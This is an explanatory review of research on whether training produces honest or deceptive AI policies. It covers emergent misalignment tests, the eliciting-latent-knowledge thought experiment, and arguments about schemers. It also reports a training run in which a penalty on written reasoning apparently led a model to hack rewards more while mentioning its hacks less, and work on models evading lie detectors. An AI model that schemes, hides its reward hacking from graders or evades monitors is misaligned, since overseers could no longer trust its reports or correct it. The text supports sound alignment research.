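Studies disagree about whether harmless data prevent emergent misalignment, partly because of the test they use. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, also presented at ICML in 2026, examined Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and found that no single property of the harmless data explained the conflicting results. The standard test uses short questions, and lengthening them changed the measured rates of misalignment substantially. The paper also identified a region of the models' internal activity that predicts whether a harmless dataset will prevent misalignment. Rewriting harmless data to fall within that region reduced misalignment in both models.

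Answer length can distort the training side of these experiments too. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) found that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model and keep it aligned through renewed training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

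The usual test has only eight questions, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the scoring model or the thresholds can substantially shift the measured misalignment rate, even when the answers are identical. This makes the rates of 40% and 0% in the comparison by Soligo and colleagues less certain. These problems do not affect their measurements of loss, weight size and tolerance for noise, which use neither test questions nor a scoring model.

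## Honest and deceptive policies that earn the same reward

Asking about something other than medicine was enough to tell whether a model's misalignment was narrow or general. A deceptive policy is harder to identify. It behaves as its trainers want because it internally represents that it is being trained or checked, and it would behave differently if it were not. It therefore gives the same answer as an honest policy on any input it takes for a test.

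Training could produce a deceptive policy, the argument goes, because reward depends only on behaviour, and some deceptive policies behave identically to honest ones throughout training. These policies earn the same reward, so something else must determine which one training produces.

The first step fails if trainers also grade the model's written reasoning or its internal activity. The second requires that the model can recognise its training and that an honest policy can earn the full reward. Suppose one of ten tests for a program is faulty, and an honest policy won't write code just to satisfy it. That policy passes nine tests, while a policy that does whatever earns the most reward passes all ten, so training favours the wrong policy. Even with a perfect reward, the two policies can earn different amounts while they are still making mistakes.

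When an honest and a deceptive policy earn the same reward, the argument doesn't determine which one training will produce. Researchers have proposed several factors that could decide it: the number of possible goals, simplicity, how much extra reasoning a policy requires, and the order of learning.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The same kind of tie can arise without any hidden goal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. A network called the predictor receives the video so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good, but the video might look good only because the camera no longer shows what is happening in the vault.

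To predict the video in such a case, the predictor has to represent what really happened. The researchers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to label. At least two possible reporters would answer correctly in all of those cases. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and expresses it in human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

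| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief replaces it with a perfect copy | Diamond | No | Yes |

The last row is a conflict test, but it can't serve as a training case because a person would label it "yes". The human simulator isn't necessarily a deceptive policy, since it can answer "yes" without representing its own training. It reports what people would believe, and in training those beliefs were always true.

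Mistakes in the labels would break the tie in favour of the human simulator, because it predicts the mistakes too. If people mislabel 1% of cases in a predictable way, the direct translator does best by giving its answers a probability of 99%, which gives an average loss of 0.056. The human simulator can bring its loss close to zero. Under the evidence account, this better fit would eventually outweigh any fixed difference in complexity.

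Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside and look for a penalty that would favour the direct translator. Penalising complexity could do this, because the human simulator contains a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. But translation gets harder as the predictor gets larger and stranger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model of human reasoning takes 1,000 units to describe and there are 20 concepts to translate. The direct translator is simpler if each concept takes 10 units (200 in total), but more complex if each takes 80 (1,600 in total).

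Penalising computation has a similar weakness. The direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but looking up an answer among trillions of variables may take more computation than simulating a person's judgement. Christiano and colleagues consider this option more promising, because simulation might need more computation if the training questions are hard enough. *ELK prize results*, a later report from their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but describes a case where this also fails.

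These counterexamples are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the researchers don't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. They want a method that works in every plausible case, so they reject a penalty as soon as they can describe one case where it fails.

### Counting the possible goals

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines "schemers", models that pursue high reward in training as a means to power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that so many different goals would lead a model to pursue reward for this reason.

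Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is one attempt at the task. A model that isn't scheming has to value those coins, the reward itself, or something closely tied to them. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because any of these goals gives it a reason to do well in training and keep its influence. More goals are compatible with scheming than with not scheming, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

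Carlsmith doesn't rely on this strict version, because it treats training as a lottery in which every goal has the same chance. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that matters little if Bob prefers Mexican food. Carlsmith accepts only a "hazy" version: many different goals lead to scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone shows why training would avoid it.

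Training can also offset a large difference in the number of goals. If schemers' goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, a ratio Carlsmith made up, and each training step halves the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough. A large training run may have a million steps. But this works only if something in training distinguishes the two kinds of goal. If they earn exactly the same reward, the reward can't separate them, and some other tie-breaker has to.

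Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, so almost every function that fits the examples gives wrong answers on other problems. Trained networks generalise anyway, even though they can also represent functions that don't. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks often had weights close to those that ordinary training finds.

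The result of a count also depends on what one counts. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, counting goals, behaviours or weight settings can give different odds for the same training run.

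In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger, another researcher who has argued that deception is likely, defended a corrected count, which counts the settings of the weights that produce each policy. A simpler policy has more settings because it leaves more weights free. Suppose a network has ten binary weights. An honest policy that fixes four of them has 2⁶ = 64 settings, and a deceptive policy that fixes seven has 2³ = 8. Five different deceptive policies like this have 40 settings in total, so the honest policy is still more likely. Ten would have 80, which would make deception more likely.

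This version of the argument relies on the evidence account. The local learning coefficient measures the same thing, which is how much of weight space a solution occupies. The addition example refutes a count that gives every function an equal chance, which removes much of the strict argument's appeal, but it doesn't refute the corrected count, because that count also explains why networks generalise.

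A network that has memorised its sums fails on new ones, so ordinary tests can expose it. But a capable schemer would do well on new tasks too, as long as it saw a reason to, so good performance on them doesn't count against scheming. Belrose and Pope's estimate of a 0.1% or lower chance that scheming arises on its own therefore seems too confident.

### Which policy is simpler

The simplicity argument relies on the same variety of goals. If nearly any long-term goal can motivate a deceptive policy to behave well in training, training can settle on the simplest one, whereas an honest policy needs a particular goal that may be complicated. In a 2022 toy analysis, Hubinger adds up the complexity of a model's knowledge, planning method and goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between honest and deceptive models.

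In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a model could save by being a schemer. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters at most, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, if only to understand what its trainers want, so it saves only the parameters that would link the concept to its motives. Making that link means picking out the concept, which takes no more than 50 bits on average if there are 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves no more than 50 parameters on average, or one 20-billionth of the model.

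This saving is negligible if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, but it may matter under the evidence account. If each extra bit halves a solution's prior probability, a 50-bit saving makes the simpler policy about 10¹⁵ times as likely. But Wurgaft and colleagues' formula raises complexity to a power β, which can be below 1. With β = 0.5 and policies that take about a million bits to describe, the same saving makes the simpler policy less than 2% more likely. Nobody has measured β for the motives of language models, so we can't tell from the size of the saving how much it matters.

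The saving might also not exist, because a schemer has to work out why reward serves its goal and when to stop pursuing reward. This may take extra circuitry that Hubinger's sum leaves out. Nobody has compared the weights needed for the two complete policies, which is the comparison that matters under the efficiency account.

Carlsmith also points out an odd implication of the argument. If training selected strongly for the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, which is unrelated to anything in its training. He doubts this would happen. One could reply that goals related to the training task are easier to acquire, but that would make the honest goal easier to acquire too.

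Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But this bias isn't very strong. The recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4o a tendency to misbehave when a user mentioned fishing. The training data rewarded that distinction, whereas a deceptive policy would earn nothing during training for distinguishing training from other situations.

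### The cost of extra reasoning

A deceptive policy has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether this is still true, while an honest policy can skip both steps. Deceptive answers may also take more work to keep consistent. For example, a murderer has to invent a story about the night of the murder and remember it, while an innocent person can simply recall what they were doing.

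Writers on deception use "the speed argument" for the claim that training disfavors deceptive policies because they do extra reasoning. The speed account concerns how fast training builds a strategy, so this argument isn't part of it. Extra reasoning can count against a policy in two ways. It may lower the reward, for example by using up time the task needs, but then the two policies don't earn the same reward. Or it may need circuitry that an honest policy doesn't, and then the argument relies on the efficiency account.

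Carlsmith compares the extra computation a schemer needs with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. If a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence and a schemer uses ten of them to decide to pursue reward, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. He generously estimates that a simpler goal saves 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving in parameters, but the two have no common unit, so the thousandfold difference is only suggestive. A model might also lose less computation by reasoning in parallel with the task, or by reasoning once and storing the conclusion.

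Both effects may be too small to make a noticeable difference in training. Suppose the extra reasoning lowered a reward of 1 by 0.001. Under the policy-gradient equation, a difference that small takes 500 times as long as a difference of 0.5 to change the balance between two policies. The outcome could easily depend more on chance and on when training stops.

### The order of learning

The outcome may instead depend on what the model learns first. Suppose a model acquires a slightly wrong goal and learns how training works while training is still correcting that goal. The model could then start to behave well to protect the goal. With no errors left, training would stop correcting it. If training had corrected the goal first, the model would have had no reason to deceive once it learned how training works.

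This argument combines the speed account with path dependence. Like a perfect shortcut, the deceptive policy keeps its lead because it leaves no error that would train the honest one. Carlsmith notes that the order in which the policies arise stops mattering if training favours one kind for some other reason and can always reach it. The lock-in experiments suggest that both outcomes are possible.

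Current language models learn about machine learning during pretraining, before they receive any reward, so they may understand training before they have a stable goal for it to correct. By then they have also learned what honesty is, so it is unclear whether this order favours honest or deceptive policies.

### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, brings these arguments together. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many internal patterns, each of which gains or loses influence during training. The patterns to expect are those whose actions cause training to strengthen them. To see which ones those are, one draws a causal graph. For a programming agent, a simplified version is

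actions → test results and ratings → reward → influence after training → long-run outcomes

Each arrow means that one thing helps to cause the next. A motive can lead to high reward by aiming at almost any point along this chain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from an AI safety organisation, describes three families of motives that do about equally well:

| Family | What it aims at | Why it earns high reward |
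|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence after training | Reward is the aim itself or leads straight to it |
| Schemers | A long-run outcome, such as more paperclips | They need influence later to bring the outcome about |
| Mixtures of other motives | Several things that training rewards, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater | Together the motives cover all the situations in training |

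The motives developers intend may earn slightly less reward than any of the three if the reward is flawed, as with the faulty test. This makes them less likely to emerge but doesn't rule them out, since no real training run selects perfectly for reward. Many current models never try some of the hacks that would earn more reward, so they never learn them.

The graph doesn't show which of several equally successful families will appear. In the model, that depends on priors, which cover every influence except selection on behaviour, including pretraining, simplicity, the number of goals and the amount of reasoning required. The model resembles the evidence account, but with reward in place of fit to the data. It groups the priors without measuring them, so it can't yet predict which family will appear.

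Redwood Research suggests one reason to expect fitness-seekers instead of schemers. A schemer has an extra rule, which is to pursue reward only while doing so serves its long-term goal. If reward and that goal never diverge during training, the part of the circuit that handles divergence goes unused and may gradually disappear, leaving a model that simply pursues reward. This argument relies on the efficiency account, and the process needs more time and weight decay than many fine-tuning runs provide.

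Developers also select among models when they test them and retrain those that fail. A model whose goal is immediate reward may reveal that goal in such a test, but one whose goal is influence after training has a reason to hide its goal. Redwood Research therefore warns that repeatedly training away visible misbehaviour could leave motives that are harder to notice.

A 2026 clarification emphasised that AI systems that behave identically in training can behave very differently later, depending on their motives. It also conceded that the model omits reflection. A capable AI system might think about its own aims and revise them, and systems that share a memory might pass aims on to one another. Culture similarly shapes many human motives in ways that natural selection doesn't explain. The model's author thinks reflection might turn out to be the main source of AI motives, in which case a graph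 of the training process would be little help in predicting how such a system eventually behaves.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote while reasoning, as well as to its actions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The figures appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

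During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and that their number rose by 26%, in line with those features:

| | Start of training | End of training |
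|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this assumption, unmentioned hacks quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall in vocabulary therefore exaggerates how much the model stopped acknowledging its hacks, and it doesn't show whether the model hacked less.

In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. Training had strengthened any behavior that avoided the penalty, and the model could avoid it by leaving out certain words while still earning the reward from the hack.

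The result doesn't show why the model stopped using the penalised words. A model can learn to avoid words as it learns any other writing style, without representing that anyone is checking. Its reasoning would then be less informative, but the policy would not be deceptive in the sense used here. Showing deception would require evidence that the model left out the words because it represented being checked, and that it would otherwise have included them.

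Training against other signs of dishonesty raises the same issue. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) found that language models trained with a lie detector can learn either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the training conditions.

### Evidence that could separate the two

If a policy has learned the wrong goal but isn't deceptive, the mistake shows up as soon as the inputs change. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and found that it had learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes corrected this. Similar extra cases wouldn't correct a deceptive policy that recognised them as training, because it would behave well on them too.

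Carlsmith discusses a different kind of conflict test, the honest test, in which developers make revealing its aims the model's best option and truthfully tell it so. They might offer a high reward for a harmful answer and give the model good evidence that the offer is real. A model that only wants reward in the current episode should accept, but a schemer may refuse, because the developers don't know what it wants and it may expect to gain more by waiting.

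Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence against reward-seeking than against scheming. Suppose 80% of models are honest, 10% seek reward and 10% are schemers, and that the test flags 90% of reward-seekers, 20% of schemers and 1% of honest models. Among the models that pass, about 1% are reward-seekers and 9% are schemers. These numbers are invented, and the detection rates depend on the model believing the offer. Redwood Research expects it to be difficult to convince models, especially if developers have trained them on earlier tests of the same kind.

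Evidence from inside the network doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Many honest models will represent that they are being tested, so finding such a representation is weak evidence of deception. Researchers could test whether the good behaviour depends on the representation by suppressing or reversing it and comparing the answers. An honest policy should answer much as before, while a deceptive one should answer differently. The experiment would need controls for general damage to the network, and it could miss a second representation that serves the same purpose.

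The difference between the direct translator and the human simulator is easier to test, because experimenters can know the truth when the labelers don't. They could train a reporter on labels from people who see only part of the evidence, keeping only the cases those people get right, and then test it on cases they would get wrong. Correct answers on the test cases would point to direct translation, and answers that repeat the labelers' mistakes would point to simulation. Repeating the experiment with larger predictors would test the claim that translation becomes harder as predictors grow.

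The tie-breakers need a comparison like the one Soligo and colleagues made between narrow and general misalignment. In small, contained models, researchers could build an honest policy and a deceptive one that earn the same reward, then measure the weights each needs and how well each tolerates noise. They could then continue training both on the shared task alone, with several seeds and different strengths of weight decay. If both ended up honest, or both deceptive, that would show that training favors one policy for reasons other than reward. If each stayed as it was, which policy was learned first would matter most. A policy that researchers install may differ from one that arises on its own, so they would also need to vary when a model learns about its training and check whether that changes which policy forms.
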